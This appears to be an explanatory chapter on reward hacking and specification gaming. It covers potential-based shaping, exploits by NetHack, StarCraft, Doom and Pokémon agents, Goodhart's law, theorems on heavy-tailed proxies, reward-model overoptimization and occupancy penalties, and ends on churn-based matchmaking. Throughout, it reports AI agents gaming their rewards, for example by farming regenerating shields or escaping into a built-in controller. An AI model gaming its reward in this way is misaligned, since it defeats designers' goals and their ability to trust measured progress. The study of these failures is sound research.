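Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent more far-sighted, and it then needs a bonus about five times as large. The discounted bonus can never exceed its face value, but the value of the loop grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the loop eventually becomes worth more than any fixed bonus. In the row for 0.95, the agent is instead so short-sighted that a reward 100 steps away is worth almost nothing to it, and raising the discount factor would help up to a point.

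Designers usually want far-sighted agents, because long tasks require them. Limiting the length of the race may be easier than continuing to raise the bonus. If the race stopped after 200 steps, an agent could earn at most 60 points by looping, even without discounting. It would earn 10 points from the targets along the course, so any bonus above 50 would make finishing worth more than looping.

### Shaping a reward without changing the answer

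An agent rewarded only at the finish may never get there, so designers add intermediate rewards, such as the targets in CoastRunners, to make the task easier to learn. This is called reward shaping, and Krakovna and colleagues attribute the agent's behaviour in that game to poorly designed reward shaping.

The problem was known long before that boat. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

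Klassen reduces this to a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To encourage the bicycle towards the goal, the designer adds 3 points for every move in that direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can go back and forth indefinitely and eventually earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

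The designer can fix this by subtracting as much for moving away as they add for moving closer. To do this, the designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to each reward. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let Φ be any function that assigns a potential to each state, a state being the complete situation the agent is in. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the shaping term

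F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The best policy under the new reward is then also the best policy under the old one. To see why, add up the discounted shaping terms for an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one in the third, and so on along the line. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. The last part shrinks towards nothing as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their order can't change. (In a task that ends, the last part doesn't shrink away, and the usual safeguard is to give the final state a potential of zero.)

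An agent therefore earns nothing extra by looping. If it leaves s₀ and returns k steps later, it collects γᵏΦ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) in shaping terms, which is zero without discounting. With discounting, this is usually a little above or below zero, but over endless laps the amounts add up to −Φ(s₀), the same total as for an agent that heads for the finish.

Ng and colleagues also proved something close to the converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless.)

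In the invented race, the designer could drop the points for targets and use a potential that rises along the course. Circling would then earn nothing, and any positive bonus would make finishing the best policy. This works only because the designer has removed the points from the original reward. If the points stay, with a bonus of 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, circling is the best policy. Adding potential-based shaping cannot change that, because the theorem guarantees that such shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy is an exploit.

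Potential-based shaping also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with this shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a set of initial guesses, which can be bad. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that its benefit depends on the agent's other initial estimates and on the task's own rewards. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, as Klassen notes, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for a learning algorithm.

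### Camping in NetHack

Most designers can't calculate the best policy in advance, so they see it only when an agent plays. Dharna and colleagues say that the agents that camped on the early levels in the 2021 NetHack competition learned this behaviour, but the organisers' report suggests that people were responsible for much of it.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that ranked entries by number of wins and broke ties by median in-game score. No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the contest. Entrants had to play every type of character, and keeping the weaker ones alive was a good way to raise the median. Some teams deliberately kept their agents on the top levels of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters. The organisers think this probably contributed to the large number of deaths from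 starvation, since agents that don't explore can easily run out of food.

The top three entries were hand-written programs that did no learning. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the strategy of the winner, AutoAscend, was to stay on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descend quickly. Many of its characters never got that far. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) analysed 3,402 of AutoAscend's games and found that they fell into two groups. In one, the program spent a very long time on the first level and did not go deeper before the game ended. In the other, it descended rapidly, sometimes as far as dungeon level 11.

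Agents that learned from the score had behaved differently a year earlier. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports that its agents reached dungeon level 5.4 on average when playing monks, although the paper already expressed doubt that the score was a sufficient reward for learning to win. The score alone evidently doesn't force an agent to camp. In the competition, entrants made 631 submissions over 144 days and got feedback on how each performed, so programmers were making updates in much the same loop that a learning algorithm runs.

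Hambro and colleagues had some reason to trust the score. A player can win NetHack with as few as 12,200 points, but the average winning run by a human scores 6.98 million. That average covers only winning runs, however, and AutoAscend's median score was 5,300. At that level an agent can add a lot to its score without getting any nearer to the amulet. The organisers concluded that many teams had raised their scores at the expense of descending, and suggested that a future contest might count achievements instead. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the change in score as the reward, but judges its agents mainly by a separate measure of progress.

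### Shields that grow back

The StarCraft case is clearer, because the agents did learn the exploit. In the benchmark by Samvelyan and colleagues, a separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and the goal is to win as many battles as possible. The default shaped reward gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for winning.

Some enemies belong to a race called the Protoss, whose shields regenerate if nobody hits them for a while. Agents earned reward for damaging a shield and could earn it again once the shield had regenerated. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let the units' shields recover and then attacked again. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lightweight version of the benchmark, notes that the total reward for a battle has a nominal maximum of 20 but can exceed it because of regeneration.

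A potential-based version would have subtracted reward whenever a shield regrew, so a full cycle of damage and recovery would have earned nothing, apart from the small effect of discounting.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case in which Jakob Foerster and his colleagues were training agents to fight battles in StarCraft. Rewards were rising and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player, which is fairly competent, then took over their units and fought for them. The researchers changed how the environment handled its boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take control, and the agents then found another exploit.

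The order of these events is uncertain. Foerster places the second exploit in the "first experiments", which had no reward shaping. Agents presumably earned nothing for damage then, so there would have been no shield exploit to patch. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence that closing one exploit drives agents to the next. But it is more worrying in one respect, because the researchers wanted to reward winning, and the agents still found a way to earn that reward without learning to fight.

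### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues use this difference to sort their cases. In the first group, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it by behaviour that follows the scoring rules but misses the goal. Rewarding damage to a shield that grows back is one such flaw. The remedy is usually to change what earns reward. In the second group, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint that its designers took for granted. The remedy is usually to repair the environment, as with the StarCraft boundary.

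An agent that played Pokémon Red belongs to the first group. Its designer, Whidden, wanted it to explore, so he rewarded it for each screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. It soon left the starting room, but then stayed near some animated water and flowers in the first town because the animation kept producing screens that counted as new. After Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

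The second group includes an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. It had to survive monsters that throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing, which no player can do in the real game. Rewarding survival was sensible, but the imitation was wrong about how the monsters behaved.

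Sometimes either remedy would work. Dharna and colleagues point out that the StarCraft researchers could have penalised agents whenever the built-in player took over, and the same behaviour would then have counted as a flaw in the reward. In a game of hide-and-seek on an endless plain, the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers walled in the playing area and also penalised agents for leaving it. The division is therefore more useful for choosing repairs than for classifying exploits.

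The problem in the second group extends beyond shoddy simulators. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying fault is a false assumption, often one the designer never considered, and that real systems rest on such assumptions too. Their example is a traffic management program whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs.

### A penalty for hiding the dirt

If a designer already knows the exploit, an obvious remedy is to penalise it. Constrained reinforcement learning does this by giving the agent a second quantity, called a cost, which it must keep low while it raises the reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a simple version on a simulated cleaning robot.

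The robot lives on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, with a bin on another. It can move, vacuum up dirt, empty its load into the bin, or put a rug over the dirt. It can carry only one unit of dirt at a time, and each run lasts 40 steps. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin.

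Osei first checked that the sensor scored good and bad cleaning about the same. On 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered everything averaged 24.0 on the sensor and delivered nothing, while an honest policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units.

She then trained an agent on the changes in the sensor reading, in a single fixed layout. She added potential-based shaping that led it towards the dirt and, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 training runs, its final policy covered two units and delivered none. The shaping couldn't make delivery the better policy when the reward didn't. Covering is also much easier to find at random, because it takes one action on a dirty square, whereas a delivery requires the agent to pick up the dirt, travel to the bin and empty it there.

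Osei subtracted 2 from the constrained agent's training reward each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Covering a square raised the sensor reading by 1, so the net effect was a loss of 1. She trained the agent for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of the examples in every training update came from 20 demonstration runs by an honest policy. The final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

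The most interesting part of the study is an exact identity. Over a complete run in this world,

rise in sensor reading = units delivered + total cost.

Each unit of dirt that the robot covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to the rise in the sensor reading and 1 to the cost. Each unit it delivers adds 1 to the rise and 1 to the deliveries. So if the designer could cap the cost at K, the robot would always deliver at least the rise minus K. Osei proves this but didn't train an agent with a hard cap. A robot that stood still would also satisfy the guarantee, since both the rise and the deliveries would be zero.

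Osei's figures are 2 = 0 + 2 for the first agent and 3 = 2 + 1 for the constrained agent. The second sum doesn't fit her description of the constrained policy as free of abandonment. With no covering, a cost of 1 means the robot finished the run with one unit of dirt on board. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because a rise of 2 from 20 gives a reading of 22, but she reports 23.

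The study also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the constrained agent also had demonstrations and longer training, and Osei reports no test that separates their effects. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards those of the unconstrained agent even though the penalty was still in place. This suggests that the penalty could discourage covering but the agent needed the demonstrations to keep delivering. Osei claims the result only for the one layout.

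A more general limit follows from the identity. Subtracting twice the cost from both sides makes the left-hand side the reward that the constrained agent trained on, leaving aside shaping and discounting, and the right-hand side units delivered minus total cost. The penalty therefore supplied the same information as the true objective in another form, although, as Osei correctly stresses, the agent never received that objective as a training signal. Applying the penalty requires somebody to know each time the robot puts a rug over dirt, and the sensor was a poor proxy because it couldn't detect dirt under the rug.

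## Why a proxy fails when it is maximised

From the start, Osei's sensor gave bad cleaning about as high a score as good cleaning. Most proxies track the goal more closely at first, as points in CoastRunners probably did among human players, but they can stop tracking it when something pursues them much harder.

Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that an observedregularity in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits it to Strathern in 1997, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao,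 Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces it to Hoskin in 1996. Goodhart's own wording is more useful here because it concerns a relationship between quantities, and a proxy is worth having only while it moves with the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which that relationship can collapse.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example from a game |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy also means choosing a large error | A clan recruits whoever topped one match's scoreboard, and gets a good player who was also lucky that day |
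| Extremal | At extreme values, the proxy and the goal no longer go together | Points go with good racing until a boat scores more than any racer can |
| Causal | The person in charge raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | A studio gives newcomers level-20 characters, but not the skill that players usually have by level 20 |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims takes advantage of the choice of proxy | Aryth's group traded an unwanted item at absurd prices because CCP used market prices to set rewards |

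Several mechanisms can make a proxy fail at once. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, in which somebody picks the existing options with the highest proxy values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failure as the easiest to beat, because a designer who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its high values. For example, a basketball team that picks players by height alone can work out in advance how well height predicts ability. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the range anybody has observed.

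### The best of 1,000 options

Suppose a designer has 1,000 options. Each has a true value V, which the designer can't see, and a proxy U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer picks the option with the highest proxy.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the winning proxy is on average

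3.24 × 1.414 ≈ 4.58.

Since V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of any given total on average:

E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.29. A designer who took the proxy at face value would expect more, but an option picked at random would have an expected true value of 0, and a designer who could see the true values would get only 3.24 on average. Widening the search to a million options raises the winner's average true value to about 3.44, while its proxy averages about 6.88.

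A noisier proxy reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Gao and colleagues show that, for normal distributions, the true value makes up the same share of the proxy score, on average, as it does of the proxy's variance. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 would have an average proxy score of about 10.2 and an average true value of about 1.0. So this kind of error can't explain why a boat would race worse as its score rose.

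The calculation relies on large errors being extremely rare. Under the standard normal distribution, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. An error above 5 then occurs once in 25 draws. Among 1,000 options, on average one error exceeds 32 and two exceed 22, while nearly all the true values still lie between −3 and 3. The option with the largest error almost always wins, whatever its true value. The winner's expected true value is about 0.08, and with 100,000 options it drops below 0.01.

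An error like this is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of the result. They assume that the error and the true value are independent, the error satisfies a slightly stronger form of heavy-tailedness, and the true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. If someone then accepts only options whose proxy is above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold, the average true value of the accepted options approaches that of random ones. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold instead increases the expected true value without limit.

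El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They find that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In the example above, an option with a high proxy score u has an expected true value of roughly 3/u, which falls slightly as u rises.

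### Staying close to the original model

Companies that train language models have a standard precaution against errors in the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its output then serves as the reward for the language model. To keep the language model close to its original behaviour, designers subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

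KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x and Q(x) is the probability that the original would have. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and grows as the trained model favours outputs that the original rarely produced.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, there is then a policy that reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Take the 1/x² tail again. The original model produces an output with a reward above a million once in a trillion times. A model that did so once in 10,000 times would have an average reward at least 100 higher, but its KL divergence would be only about

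(1/10,000) × log(100,000,000) ≈ 0.002.

It would answer as before the other 9,999 times, so users would hardly notice any improvement.

To see whether real reward models have such tails, Kwa and colleagues used two openly available reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chat model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but found none with a reward high enough to justify the penalty. Producing the best of these texts 1 percent of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by a few hundredths.

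This is only moderately reassuring. The larger of the two reward models was small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The favourable theorems also require the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that this assumption fails in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the problem without assuming independence. On the other hand, the heavy-tail theorem shows only that bad policies with a low penalty exist, and training might never produce them.

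### Two theorems about imperfect proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. They found that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rank all policies equal, which makes it useless. The result also holds for any smaller set of policies that contains some policy together with all slight variations on it, so considering only policies that are nearly the best under the proxy doesn't prevent hacking.

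The proof is short if the agent can also choose at random between whole policies before it starts. Suppose that a useful proxy and the true reward never conflict. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both, and the two rewards can be rescaled so that the best policy is worth 1 and the worst 0. Now suppose that another policy is worth 0.4 under the proxy and 0.6 under the true reward. A coin toss between the best and worst policies is worth 0.5 under both, so switching to it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction arises whenever a policy's two values differ, because the value of some lottery between the best and worst policies falls between those two values. The two values must therefore always be equal, so the two rewards rank policies identically.

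More proxies can be unhackable when the agent has a finite list of policies. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic above the other two rooms together, which are worth 2 to the owner.

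Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable when cleaning can be randomised. Cleaning only the attic, 60 percent of the time, is worth 0.6 under both the proxy and the owner's reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic 50 percent of the time, is worth 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 to the owner. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, although the second is better for the owner.

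Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful unhackable proxy, distinct from the true reward, exists for any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition. If we plot each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on one line, so two policies are not enough. A proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rank them equal. The paper also extends the theory to agents that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment, as the Doom agent did. It finds a similar impossibility there, but no guarantee of an exception for finite lists.

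Hackability says nothing about how much an agent can lose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that omit something people value, and give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Their illustration is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue a, quality of engagement b, diversity of content c and community well-being d. Its utility is their sum, and limited attention and screen space impose the constraint

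a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100.

The proxy counts only a and b. Suppose that a and b start at 1 and that c and d start at 7, for a utility of 16. Moving resources towards a and b raises utility at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still rise until a and b reach about 7.07 and c and d fall to zero, which leaves a utility of about 14.1, lower than at the start.

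The theorem covers harsher cases, where reducing a neglected attribute always frees something for the others. For any level of utility, however low, an agent that keeps raising a fixed proxy will eventually push utility below it if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the agent uses. The theorem assumes that people value every attribute and that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad overall. Suitably diminishing returns satisfy the second assumption.

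Neither theorem shows how often proxies fail in practice. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if the loss is tiny and no learner would ever reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing reward would give a low rank to a policy that solves climate change, but this does no harm because a robot is very unlikely to find such a policy while learning to wash dishes. They wrote in 2022 that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

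Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely and nobody revises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who keeps revising the proxy can get steady improvement, provided that the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Game designers make this kind of revision when they patch a game, but Destiny's players found another place to farm within a day.

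### How far a reward model can be pushed

To find the point at which a proxy begins to do harm, researchers need some measure of the true reward. Human judgements were too expensive for Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

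They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much like the designer with 1,000 options. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each, with distance from the original model measured as d = √KL. The gain in gold score was

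R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where the constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared by twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and loses its gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance. To take invented values, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers.

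The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Independent normal errors alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, because they would have let it keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure. For instance, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and go on rewarding length in answers far longer than any in the data.

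Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score suffered less from over-optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend heavily on their settings. They also calculated the benefit of training a new reward model on fresh data at regular intervals. If α and β stayed the same, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score.

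Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results of these methods too, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results.

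Still, Aouad and colleagues used another model as their gold standard, as Gao and colleagues had. Such experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its gold model, but can't detect a difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation. They also expected their language models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

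### Abrupt failures

Gao and colleagues' curves bend gradually, so someone who could see the gold score would have time to stop near the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases that would give much less warning. They designed nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing a patient's blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

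For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. One such case involved cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The researchers wanted to minimise the average journey time, but rewarded the average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never let it merge. The cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered the stuck one, so the average speed rose, but the average journey time rose too.

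Finer control and longer training also mattered, as well as network size. In the traffic task, agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Larger networks did not lower the true reward with this proxy, but longer training eventually did.

Greater ability can also help. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and Pan and colleagues took the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks dodged better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

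Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies to be faulty, so the five failures don't show how often proxies fail in general. The suddenness of the failures matters more, because tests on a smaller agent may not reveal what a larger one will do. All these agents acted in simulators, so the results don't show whether language models would behave the same way when training improves their reasoning.

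### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, but agents still exploited the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar, simple case for reward models, in which the reward is a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature. The reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it makes acceptable answers less common.

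*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this pattern into its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, which represents familiar behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, though it may be completely wrong about situations that hardly ever occur. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In CoastRunners, the base policy would be the way people race, and the boat in the lagoon would presumably count as hacking.

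This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. It excludes proxies that nobody would have chosen, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and small losses that still leave the agent better than the base policy. If the correlation fails only in unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to penalise the agent for spending time in them.

To do this, Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ gives the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. They measure the difference between two policies by the chi-squared divergence,

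χ² = E[μ(s,a)/μ₀(s,a)] − 1,

where μ₀ belongs to the base policy and the average is over the new policy's behaviour. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and H the gain in true reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. They prove that

H ≥ (1/r)(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

as long as the new policy never does anything that the base policy would never do.

Suppose the boat spends 1 percent of its time circling under the base policy and 50 percent under a new one, and the two policies are otherwise alike. The divergence χ² is then about 24. With a correlation of 0.8, the square root in the formula is about 3. If the proxy gain G is 4, the true gain must be at least 1.3. A proxy gain of 2 would not guarantee any true gain.

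The designer can't observe H, but can train the agent to raise the right-hand side by maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty should be. Even then, the agent may not improve on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues guarantee an improvement only if the right-hand side rises above zero.

The proposal uses the chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive to rare behaviour than the KL divergence in the usual penalty. If circling were a hundred times rarer under the base policy, the χ² in the example would be about a hundred times larger, but the KL divergence would rise only from 1.6 to 3.9. Unlike the proposal, the usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation, not where those actions lead. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time is close to the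 base policy by that standard, even though the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on five tasks. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions, so the penalties in that row differ only in the choice of divergence.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, χ² occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
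|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did worse than its base policy when trained without a penalty and better when trained with the occupancy penalty. Training with the occupancy penalty achieved more than 80 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only about 11 percent in the pandemic task. For the language model, the occupancy penalty had a small advantage over the usual KL penalty, less than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

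These figures probably overstate how well both penalties work. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't identify. In the language model test, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. They didn't train an agent on it directly because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

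The method also has practical drawbacks. It needs a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and estimating the occupancy divergence means training another neural network alongside the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to correct the proxy itself. It proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired reward can't make the agent perform worse than the reference policy, which rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

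A penalty on unfamiliar behaviour discourages good surprises as well as bad ones. A Go program penalised for departing from ordinary human play would have had a reason to avoid Move 37. In principle, the formula avoids this problem when the proxy correlates perfectly with the designers' goal, as AlphaGo's reward did, because the penalty then falls to zero. With an imperfect proxy, the penalty applies to brilliant unfamiliar moves as well as to exploits.

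## How recommender systems maximise engagement

The company that runs an online game also keeps a score that players don't see, which is the number of people who come back. It can raise that number through matchmaking, which means choosing whom each person plays against. Matchmaking is a small version of what a recommender system does when it chooses posts or videos. Both are often used to increase engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits.

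### Pairing players to keep them playing

Matchmaking systems usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a fair game most. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), by a team that included researchers at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), instead proposed pairing people so that as few as possible would stop playing. The paper called a player's chance of stopping for a set period the churn risk. In one of EA's games, this risk varied a good deal with the player's last three results, which the paper's table appears to list from oldest to latest.

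| Last three results | Players who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

A win after two losses roughly halves the risk compared with a third loss. The next result matters less for a player who has won twice.

Suppose four people are waiting to play. Ann is a strong player who has just lost twice. Cal is equally strong, Bea and Dev are equally weak, and all three have just won twice. Fair matchmaking pairs Ann with Cal and Bea with Dev. If everyone has an even chance of winning, the four churn risks add up to 16.75 percentage points. If Ann instead plays Bea and Cal plays Dev, and the stronger player wins 80 percent of the time, Ann's risk falls from 3.85 to 3.1 points and the total falls to 16.36. A system that minimises churn would therefore choose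 the two lopsided matches.

For a full waiting pool, Chen and colleagues give every possible pair a weight, which is the sum of the two players' churn risks if they meet. A skill model estimates the probability of each result, and a churn model estimates how likely each player is to stop after it. For players i and j,

weight = Σ P(result) × (churn risk of i after it + churn risk of j after it).

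A standard algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the smallest total weight.

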